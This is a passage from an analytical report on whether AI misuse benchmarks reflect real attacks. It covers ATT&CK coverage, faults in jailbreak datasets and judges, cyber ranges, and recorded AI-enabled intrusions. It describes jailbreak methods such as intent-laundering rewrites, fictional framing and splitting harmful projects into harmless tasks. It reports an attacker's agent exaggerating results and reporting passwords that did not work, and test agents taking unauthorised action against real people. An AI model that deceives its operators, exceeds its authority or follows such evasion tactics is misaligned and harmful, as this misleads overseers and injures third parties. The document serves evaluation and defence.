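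| Obfuscated Files or Information | Disguising code so that security software misses it | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | Collecting files from a computer | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | Disabling or getting round security software | 54.9% |
| Process Injection | Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral Movement | Moving from one computer to others on the network | 6.5% |

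Lateral Movement is a tactic, which is a broader category than the other entries in the table. The most common tactic was Defense Evasion, which appeared in 84.4% of accounts and includes both obfuscation and impairing defences.

The shares overlap because someone can use one account to write malware, disguise it and collect files with it. Since 69% and 64.7% add up to 133.7%, at least 33.7% of the accounts must have been used both to develop capabilities and to obfuscate files. The first four shares add up to 244.5%, so these percentages can't serve as *p*, whose values have to add up to 1.

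An assessor can use shares of observations instead. Lateral movement then falls from 6.5% to 0.7%, and malware development, which 560 accounts asked for, falls from 67.3% to about 4%. This method gives more weight to accounts that used many techniques. To prevent that, the assessor could give each account a total weight of 1, divided equally among its techniques, but this requires data on individual accounts.

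Anthropic could classify only the activity it detected, and including only accounts with enough detail to classify may skew the figures towards those that did a lot. The counts also omit any technique that a summary left out, and Guru and colleagues give no figure for agreement between coders. This matters little for malware development but a good deal for a small category like lateral movement.

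### What attackers ask for and what victims see

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses an earlier version of the same data. Among the techniques for getting into a victim's network, phishing made up 44% and exploiting software flaws 32%. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts phishing at 16% and software flaws at 31% in the breaches Verizon recorded from all sources. Phishing evidently makes up a much larger share of the help attackers seek from AI than of the ways into breached organisations. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising phishing's success rate against organisations, although Verizon's data excludes fraud against individuals.

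Published threat reports show a different mix of techniques. The five most common in the STIX dataset were transferring tools to a compromised computer, encrypting data to disrupt the victim, obfuscating files, phishing, and sending stolen data out through the channel used to control the malware. Only obfuscation is also among the four most common techniques in Anthropic's data. The difference is partly because attackers write malware on their own computers, where the victim's investigators can't observe them.

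Anthropic's data is the better source of *p* for testing whether a model refuses to help attackers, because it records what attackers ask a model to do. The techniques found in breaches are more relevant when testing whether a model could carry out a typical attack by itself.

A benchmark's mix of techniques can depend more on what is easy to grade than on what attackers do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its test set covers ATT&CK incompletely. The test set concentrates on techniques for which the researchers could write detailed prompts and check the answers automatically, and the paper notes that defence evasion often depends on the platform. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but thin coverage of defence evasion would leave out much of what the people using the banned accounts wanted.

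### Common techniques and high-risk attackers

Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk among the techniques. Stealing stored passwords and logging in to other machines remotely were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the rest. Defence evasion and phishing were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

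Malware development would therefore be near the top of a list of priorities ranked by frequency, but lateral movement would be there if the list were ranked by risk. A 500-item benchmark that matched the shares of observations would have only three or four items on lateral movement, and it would need about 1,400 items to include ten. A better plan is to add extra lateral-movement items, report their success rate separately, and weight them by their share of observations when calculating the overall rate.

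Weighting each account by its risk score would raise the lateral-movement accounts only from 6.5% of the total to 7.8%, because their average score is about a fifth higher than the overall average. The scores can help rank accounts for investigation, but they don't measure harm. Guru and colleagues add the score's three parts rather than multiplying them, so an account with working malware and no known victim still gets a substantial score. They also say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

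The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to risk. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The accounts with the highest risk scores stood out more for how they linked techniques together than for how many they used, and a list of separate techniques can't show those links. A benchmark could test every technique on such a list, one at a time, without testing whether a model will carry out a whole attack.

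### Behaviour that has no category

All 13,873 observations fit ATT&CK because Guru and colleagues searched the summaries only for ATT&CK techniques, so the fit isn't evidence that ATT&CK is complete. They point out that version 18 had no entry for an AI agent that runs the stages of an attack and decides what to do next without human direction, a capability that distinguished the one espionage operation with a score of 100.

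Verizon's analysis has the same limitation. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example of malware, and concluded that attackers mostly use AI for well-known methods. But Verizon acknowledges that this kind of analysis can't identify new techniques, only rare ones, because every technique it counts must already be in ATT&CK.

MITRE has since added techniques that involve AI to the catalogue, according to the October release notes in its *Updates* (2026). Someone could now go back to the 832 summaries and code behaviour that had no label in June.

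Revisions also make old and new figures harder to compare. Version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026), and reorganised the Impair Defenses technique (Elastic, *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*). If an assessor codes a benchmark with the current version but takes *p* from Anthropic's figures, Defense Evasion will appear to have no test items. To avoid this, the assessor has to convert one set of data to the version used by the other before comparing them.

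### Categories that are too broad

Any scheme can fit every attack if its categories are broad enough. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reports that all 133 incidents it reviewed fitted its categories, but 81 (61%) were in a single category, "Misuse". Under that scheme, a benchmark with enough items on fake celebrity videos would cover 61% of the record, even if it had nothing on malware or fraud.

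Merging categories can never lower coverage or increase the distance, so benchmark authors have an incentive to do it. Suppose the invented benchmark combined decomposition and automated jailbreaks under the heading "evading safeguards". The combined category would make up 55% of the record and 60% of the benchmark, which looks like a close match, and the distance would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. Attacks in the combined category would succeed five times in 60, or 8.3%, and the reweighted success rate would fall from 27.6% to 12.1%, although neither the model nor the attacks had changed.

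If categories are very narrow, however, few will have *k* items, and coders will disagree about where attacks belong. But even with 507 types, Iyer and colleagues found 60 that each contained at least ten distinct techniques, including one with 126.

A sensible way to split a category is to separate groups of items with sharply different attack success rates. In the combined category above, attacks succeed 40% of the time on one group and 2% on the other.

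## Checking jailbreak and harmful-request sets

Many of the requests that researchers use to measure refusals come from AdvBench and HarmBench. StrongREJECT, a 2024 set of 313 forbidden requests, includes 25 taken directly from AdvBench. A fault in an older set can therefore affect scores on newer ones. An assessor should check how the requests are worded, how the attacks try to get round a refusal, and which answers the judge counts as successes.

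### Wording that gives the request away

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) asked whether models refuse these requests because they are harmful or because they sound harmful. Both work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models, so they have a commercial interest in finding fault with free datasets. But they published their instructions and settings, so others can repeat the work.

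Golchin and Wetter first looked for the most common words and phrases in the two sets combined. Phrases like "without getting caught", "commit identity theft" and "steal sensitive information" kept recurring. The researchers call these triggering cues and argue that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves so openly. Their word clouds show that the cues are common, but not what share of the items contain one.

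Their claim about attackers comes from earlier research on deception and security, not from records of misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report only partly supports it. One Iranian operator made openly malicious requests, and Claude refused most of them. Others changed their wording when they met resistance. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to score radio staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator kept it but gave it a neutral name. The people behind an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia also negotiated milder wording after refusals. Real attackers evidently use both blunt and neutral language, while AdvBench consists almost entirely of blunt requests.

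To test how much wording mattered, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request. It replaced loaded words with neutral ones and moved the request from the real world to an invented setting, such as a game. They sent the original and rewritten requests to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. For each request that failed, GPT-5.1 used the failures as feedback to write further versions.

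| Request set | Original requests | Rewritten once | After the last rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 4% | 88% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 11% | 79% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT | 4% | 88% | 98% |

These are average attack success rates across the ten models. GPT-4o complied with none of the original AdvBench requests but with 81% of the rewritten ones.

The result would mean little if the rewriting had removed the harm along with the alarming words. To check for this, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-4o state the harmful aim of each original request, and a judge rated every response against that aim. A response counted as a success only if it was unsafe and its details would work in the real world with reasonable adjustments. The judge rated at least 95% of every model's unsafe responses as practical, so the second condition made almost no difference. GPT-5.1 was also the judge, so if it wrongly thought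 that a rewritten request kept the original aim, it might make the same mistake when rating the response, though Golchin and Wetter did compare its ratings with human ones.

The paper concludes that cues largely drive refusals, but its experiment can't establish this because it changed both the wording and the setting. The new setting was fictional, and wrapping a request in fiction is a well-known jailbreak by itself. Separating the two effects would require testing neutral wording in a real setting and the original wording in a fictional one.

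Even that would not settle whether a model is reacting to alarming words alone, since those words are also evidence of what someone wants. A model can reasonably infer bad intent from "without getting caught". Testing it on harmless requests that contain the same words can show whether it is reacting only to the words.

Whatever the cause, a low success rate on the original requests is poor evidence of how a model will respond to requests with the same aims but different wording. This matters for any claim about people who rephrase a request after a refusal.

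### The same request many times over

Golchin and Wetter also looked for near-duplicates. They used a program that turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists, and then scored how similar each pair of lists was. The highest possible score is 1. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's items had at least one near-duplicate.

There is no agreed similarity threshold for calling two requests duplicates, so school mathematics problems served as a baseline. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of the mathematics problems. HarmBench did much better, with 16% of its items duplicated against 3.5% of the mathematics problems. The baseline is imperfect because mathematics problems describe many different situations, while AdvBench's items often begin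 with the same few words. Requests with similar wording can also be for different things.

For their own experiments, they merged items above 0.9, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520. A success rate on all 520 therefore gives extra weight to the requests the set repeats most. A random sample may still contain several versions of the same request.

### Comparing the requests with real ones

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with real queries from ordinary chatbot use, not with attacks. The prompts were about three times as similar to one another (0.18 to 0.19 on average) as to the queries (less than 0.06).

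Any set of requests on a narrow subject would give a similar result. Fifty attempts to learn a murderer's name, copied straight from the publisher's logs, would resemble one another far more than they resembled readers' ordinary questions, even though they would be a representative sample of real attacks.

Kaur's more informative finding is that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as they were from the ordinary queries, so they can't both closely match the same mix of real attacks. Finding out which is closer would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur considers building one more urgent than expanding the benchmarks.

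Some faults are visible without any outside data. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 18,000 pairs of questions and responses from six sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. It found questions that models had no reason to refuse, questions with artificial scenarios built in, and questions too vague to answer properly. It also found questions that only looked malicious, such as those asking how to do something "illegally" when the answer would be the same without that word. Huang and colleagues cut 1,823 questions to 200, and had to revise most of those.

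A request can also stop being a valid test item when safety policies change. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even newer models answered some of JailbreakBench's harmful requests without any jailbreak, possibly because current policies no longer forbid answering them.

### Getting round a refusal

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), classifies 34 of the many jailbreaks that researchers have invented. Nine search for text that makes a forbidden answer more likely, guided by the model's internal calculations or the probabilities it assigns to words. Eight use manipulative strategies that people designed, such as persuasion, and six have another language model write and improve the attack. Only five are mainly conversational, leading the model towards a forbidden answer over several turns.

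Many of the search methods compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers outside research rarely do this. Computing a gradient directly requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. People who download an open model have that access, but they can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Xu and colleagues assume that some of their attackers have full access to a model but can't retrain it, and very few real people are in that position.

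Gradient attacks can still affect closed models, because text that works on an open model sometimes works on others. But the text is often gibberish and therefore easy to detect. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity was about 4,000 for gradient attacks on one small model and about 9 for attacks in natural language.

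To learn how ordinary users try to get round refusals, Jiang and colleagues took single-message conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They kept the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful response from a model with light safety training. They read about 200 of these, identified 35 tactics, and used GPT-4 to find these and any new ones in the rest. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, which a program grouped into 5,688 clusters. The less familiar tactics included opening with a content warning, blaming the model in advance for refusing, and hiding the harm in a joke.

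The same analysis found only 162 clusters in 400 prompts from PAIR, an automated attack, and 510 in 666 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected. Much of the difference from the user logs is due to sample size. PAIR produced slightly more clusters per prompt than the user logs did, but new clusters become harder to find as a sample grows, so a fair comparison would draw the same number of prompts from each source. The number of tactics in a single prompt is less sensitive to sample size, and users combined more of them than PAIR did, with an average of 6.3 against 4.6.

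These prompts are closer to real attacks than anything in AdvBench, but they are not a representative sample of misuse. Jiang and colleagues discarded prompts that failed against their lightly trained model, so the collection doesn't show how often each tactic works. It also leaves out longer conversations. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into writing a crude joke may also have little in common with someone planning a fraud.

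Benchmarks that concentrate on unreadable attacks can also make models look safer than they are. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a talk at a 2024 workshop, reported that even the best attacks struggled to exceed a 40% success rate when they had to read like natural text and stay within a computing budget. Jiang and colleagues, however, combined users' tactics into readable attacks that succeeded on 80% of the HarmBench requests they tried against GPT-4. The two studies used different methods, so the tactics may not explain the whole gap, but the second result shows that readable attacks can have high success rates.

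### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

Decomposition is harder to test than rewording because there may be no single harmful request to refuse. An Iranian operator that Anthropic calls GTG-30006 used free accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. But the operator also split projects into ordinary-looking web-development tasks, and Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when these tasks came in later, smaller sessions.

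Anthropic doesn't say how many requests there were or how often the divided work succeeded, so the two approaches can't be compared exactly. But a benchmark of direct requests would have tested only the first approach, where Claude did well.

Other cases in the report follow the same pattern. Claude refused two Iranian surveillance units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. One result was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities. A weapons group in Yemen hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session showed the whole plan. These cases establish that attackers use decomposition, but not how common it is.

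A single-request test misses decomposed attacks because the judge compares one response with one harmful aim, and no single response in such an attack achieves the aim. A reader could ask the publisher's chatbot whether the cook was in London on the night of the murder, then ask about the gardener's alibi, and so on through the suspects. No answer names the murderer, so the judge records each request as a failed attack, even though the reader works out the ending.

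Refusing some of the pieces doesn't help much if the attacker can ask again. Suppose a project needs *m* pieces, the model refuses each piece with probability *r*, and the attacker tries each one up to *t* times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting every piece is

$$P=(1-r^{t})^{m}$$

If the attacker needs 20 pieces and the model refuses each one 5% of the time, the attacker has a 36% chance of getting them all on the first attempt. One retry per piece raises that to 95%. A benchmark that tested the pieces separately would show the model answering 95% of harmless requests, which would look like good behaviour.

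Making the model refuse more of the individual requests that make up an attack would mostly hurt legitimate users, since far more people build login pages for honest reasons than for phishing. The safeguard has to connect requests across sessions, and sometimes across accounts, so the test has to cover the whole service, including its monitoring.

A suitable test would divide a harmful project into ordinary-looking tasks, send them in separate sessions and judge the assembled result. It would include harmless projects made from similar tasks, to show how often the provider's monitoring flags innocent people. It would also request the whole harmful project outright, to measure how much the splitting helped. Outsiders could run most of this on a public service, but only the provider could say which sessions its monitoring had connected.

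Multi-turn tests don't automatically fill this gap. Most of the multi-turn attacks that Xu and colleagues describe build up to an answer that is harmful in itself, which a judge can recognise. An attacker who uses decomposition may never get such an answer in any conversation, because they put the pieces together elsewhere.

### Answers that only look like successes

The judge used to grade responses can distort a score as much as the choice of requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three models. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Scots Gaelic and Zulu, then translated the replies back into English. It succeeded 96% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, 63% according to a trained classifier and 3% according to a language model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. It ranked first among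 the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only repeated the request in English, apparently because the model had treated the task as translation.

The classifier was stricter than the StrongREJECT judge on a persuasion-based attack, which succeeded 7% of the time under the classifier and 53% under StrongREJECT's instructions. Which of two judges is more lenient can depend on the kind of response an attack produces.

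Huang and colleagues measured how often different judges accept useless answers. They picked out responses with five obvious defects from their own results and counted how many each judge marked as successful. Nearly all of these responses were failed attacks. StrongREJECT's judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is. Huang and colleagues' own judge checks each response for particular facts and steps an attacker would need, an average of 4.3 per question.

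| What is wrong with the answer | Refusal-phrase check | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge | GuidedBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then doesn't | 8% | 31% | 22% | 6% |
| Gives only general advice | 36% | 13% | 25% | 9% |
| Restates the request | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| Is garbled | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
| Misunderstands the request | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |

A language model sorted the responses into these groups, and a few contained harmful information, so not every acceptance was an error. The comparison also favours the GuidedBench judge, because its designers defined the failures partly by whether a response lacked the facts and steps that judge checks for. Even so, a judge that accepts 64% of answers that only restate the request will greatly overrate any attack that produces many such answers.

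Judges also make the opposite mistake. Huang and colleagues found that some marked harmful answers as harmless because the answers included safety warnings or had an educational tone. Irrelevant material, such as the story in an attack that uses fiction, could hide a harmful answer in the same way. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges tend to base their verdicts on toxic language. Alarming words can therefore distort a test both when the model decides whether to refuse and when the judge reads the reply.

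Some jailbreaks with reported success rates above 90% did far worse on GuidedBench, where the best averaged about 30%. Better judging explains only part of the drop. Huang and colleagues also removed questions that models would answer without a jailbreak, and they gave partial credit. Their 30% is the average share of the required facts and steps that appeared in the responses. An attack that drew out 30% of the required content on every question would get the same score as one that drew out all of it on 30% of the questions and none on the rest. An ordinary success rate might count the first attack as 100% or as zero.

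*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges with human verdicts. On a set of 400 responses that included refusals, JADES, which breaks each harmful question into smaller ones, matched the human verdicts 92% of the time, compared with 90% for StrongREJECT's judge and 88% for HarmBench's. JADES's developers built that set, which may have favored their judge, but JADES also ranked first on a second set.

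HarmBench's judge looks much better here than in the table above, probably because it makes most of its errors on particular kinds of response. A judge's overall accuracy depends on how common those responses are in the sample. Evaluators should therefore check a judge on responses from the attack and model they are testing.

A judge's total can also be nearly right when many of its verdicts are wrong. The second set contained 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 (22%) as successful. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge, running on a different language model from the original, counted 85 (26%) as successful. Only about 55 of those were among the 73 that people had chosen. Anyone who used the judge's verdicts to decide which failures to fix would waste about a third of their effort on responses that people hadn't labelled successful, and would miss about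 18 that they had.

### What these sets are good for

Despite these faults, developers have good reasons to keep using harmful-request sets. A fixed list costs little to run, and anyone can repeat the test on another model. Some attackers make blunt requests, as in the GTG-30006 case, and a model that helped with them would be unsafe even if it resisted cleverer attacks. By Kaur's calculations, a few hundred prompts can provide useful evidence about common harms but not rare ones.

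Jailbreak and harmful-request sets are best used to detect regressions, where a new version of a model fails at something the previous version handled. The requests don't have to be typical of real attacks for this. If the settings and the judge stay the same, a change in the score comes from a change in the model or from random variation.

For example, a new version might comply with ten requests that the old one refused, and refuse none that the old one complied with. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 tests, so the developer should look for a cause, such as a recent round of training. This calculation treats the ten requests as independent, but in AdvBench they could easily be ten versions of one request. Removing duplicates makes such a result a more reliable warning and makes the test cheaper to run.

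A steady score is less informative because developers can train a model to refuse familiar phrases. Its score will then stay near zero even if it becomes more willing to help with the same requests when they are worded differently. Developers can catch this by keeping a reworded copy of each request and reporting separate success rates for the originals and the copies. The copies need replacing from time to time because a model can learn to recognise them too.

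## Checking cyberattack capability tests

Most cyberattack tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack rather than whether it refuses to, so testers usually switch off its safeguards. Alarming wording matters less in these tests, and the main question is which parts of an attack they include. A real intrusion begins when the attacker picks a victim and looks for a way in, before exploiting any flaw, and continues until they have used or sold what they took.

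### Puzzles, published flaws and simulated networks

The tasks in Cybench come from hacking competitions and use the simplest design, capture the flag. The model attacks a small system and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. This makes grading easy, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. But the tasks reflect what competition organisers consider a good puzzle, which is usually self-contained and has a planted answer.

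CVE-Bench, from 2025, asks a model to exploit serious flaws in test copies of real web applications. Each flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This resembles how attackers often target published flaws on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. The task ends once the exploit works, though in a real intrusion that may be an early step.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to link many steps together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to adapt public capture-the-flag tasks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute switched to ranges because those tasks were too simple and showed little about how a model would cope with security monitoring. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the takeover of a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s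 cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no account there, and must gain administrative control of the research computers. AISI didn't plant a route for it to find.

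Ranges also depend on someone's choice of attacks. The security company SpecterOps, which helped build Zero Energy, says in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that its scenarios are "greatest hits" from attacks its staff carried out on clients' networks. This is good evidence that the attack routes work in real companies. But the scenarios are a sample of what hired testers do, and hired testers have no reason to sell the data they reach or blackmail its owner.

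### Which tests are saturated

A test is saturated when leading models score so highly that it can't be used to distinguish between them. Capture-the-flag tasks are nearly saturated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused challenges from an earlier study at the research institute RAND. People in that study had eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots, yet almost never solved the harder challenges. In the new tests, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved every challenge without meaningful security advice from the people directing it, taking under an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total.

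AISI's own puzzles stayed difficult for a little longer. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved about 93% of the practitioner-level puzzles, according to The Decoder, and 73% of the expert-level ones. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*).

Harder tests still show differences between models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* on three sets of its own tasks: single tasks, whole attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench), and attacks on real software and hardware (FrontierCyber).

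| Test | Reported result | Can it still separate leading models? |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% | No |
| Irregular's single tasks | GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once | Barely |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run | Only by time and cost |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on easy tasks, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, and solved no "Elite" task | Yes |

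GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better on FrontierCyber's hard tasks than on its medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for these models.

Models have solved cyber ranges much faster than AISI expected. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. Less than eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported success on Zero Energy in every completed run, although GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

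Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be very high against a network built to resist attack. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The network was easier to attack than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. The result is better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of how well they can break into one.

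### Three recorded operations

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) divides the campaign into six stages. People chose the targets and presented the work to the model as legitimate security testing. Claude Code then mapped the targets' systems, found and exploited flaws, used stolen passwords to move between machines, picked out valuable data, and documented its work so that other operators could take over.

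Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from mapping to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. They also had to check the agent's claims, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

GTG-20006 is the Russian-speaking espionage operation behind the hotel wifi attacks. It mainly broke into organisations through phishing that abused the genuine sign-in process for cloud email. Anthropic found that the operation also used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if they had, to alter and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The operators also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

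The third case is a set of thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. Anthropic tracks them as GTG-50014. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials, meaning passwords or the digital keys that programs use to log in. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. Automated checks then showed which keys worked.

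These thefts could be fast. One intruder went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The criminals then sorted the stolen material and sold it or used it for extortion.

### Stages that the tests leave out

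| Stage | Recorded operations that included it | Cybench and CVE-Bench | AISI's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters-linked thefts | No | No |
| Collecting credentials in bulk from public sources | ShinyHunters-linked thefts | No | No |
| Exploiting flaws | All three | Yes | Yes |
| Moving through a network | All three | Rarely | Yes |
| Changing malware after detection | GTG-20006 | No | Partly, in Zero Energy |
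| Sorting stolen data | All three | No | No |

The tests are strongest on the middle stages of an attack, where a program can check the result. Phishing is difficult to include because it requires a victim. Testers can't safely give an agent access to the public, as AISI discovered by accident. Its *Incident Report* describes a challenge that AISI ran 122 times with open internet access. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

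A test can skip the phishing and give the model a stolen password at the start. The consultancy Booz Allen does this in part of an index described in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Given an employee's credential, Claude Mythos took administrator control of a defended network on every attempt. Starting with a stolen credential is realistic for the ShinyHunters-linked thefts, but it doesn't test whether a model can obtain one.

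Zero Energy is a poor match for those thefts because it has no cloud services. Real companies usually manage staff accounts through a cloud provider, and AISI acknowledges that a network without one is now unusual.

A model's ability to sort stolen data would be easy to test. A tester could hide a few valuable records among thousands of invented ones and count how many the model finds. The test would harm nobody, and it would cover work that AI did in all three operations.

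Of the things these tests leave out, live defenders would cost the most to add. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no security team investigates its alerts or removes the intruder. Earlier AISI ranges didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders who respond, but warn that the results will depend on how skilled those defenders are. A cheaper option is to deduct points for alarms, as the StealthCup competition did. Testers could also imitate GTG-20006 by having a security product block the model's first tool partway through the run and checking whether the model recovers.

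### Why GTG-1002 scored 100 with 30 techniques

GTG-1002 received the maximum score on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale. But Guru and colleagues found that it had used only 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the range of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the range of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

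The scale scores the attacker, the model's help and the impact, with no points for the number of techniques. GTG-1002 got full marks in all three categories. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to orchestration, meaning that the agent linked the techniques into one operation and used the result of each step to choose the next.

The score is designed to reward heavy use of AI, so it doesn't prove that orchestration made the attacks more successful. The attacks seem to have failed against most of the roughly 30 targets. Even so, two attackers could use the same 30 techniques in very different ways, one by asking an AI 30 separate questions and the other by having an agent run the whole intrusion.

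A simple calculation shows how much a benchmark made of separate tasks can miss. Suppose a model completes each step of an attack 95% of the time, and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is

$$0.95^{32}\approx 19\%$$

If the model detects each failure and retries once, its chance of completing a step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all 32 rises to about 92%. On a test that allowed one attempt at each separate step, it would score 95% whether or not it could detect and correct its mistakes. GTG-1002's agent lacked that ability when it reported passwords that didn't work.

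Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this pattern. It solved 20 of 22 individual tasks but averaged only 59% on scenarios. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Irregular argues that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk. It does when the attacker links the tasks for the model, as GTG-1002 did with software that divided the campaign into tasks, tracked progress and passed results between agents. But if the model has to link the tasks itself and can't, separate tests would seem to overestimate the risk. Testers should therefore run models inside the kinds of frameworks that attackers use, some of which are public.

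Ranges can also require more independence than attackers need. In one of Anthropic's examples, GTG-1002's agent worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. A model that gets stuck on a range might succeed with that much help. AISI acknowledges that human guidance could have improved its Zero Energy results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Testers could add runs in which a person may step in up to three times, and report those results separately.

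### Google DeepMind's tests from real cases

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to build a cyber benchmark from recorded misuse. The Google DeepMind team started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's wider records of security breaches, and chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks (which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker) and two kinds of attack on websites.

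The team then asked which stages of an attack take the most time and money, since AI could make the biggest difference there. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. They estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The team called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

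| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing malware and other tools | 35.9% | 9 |
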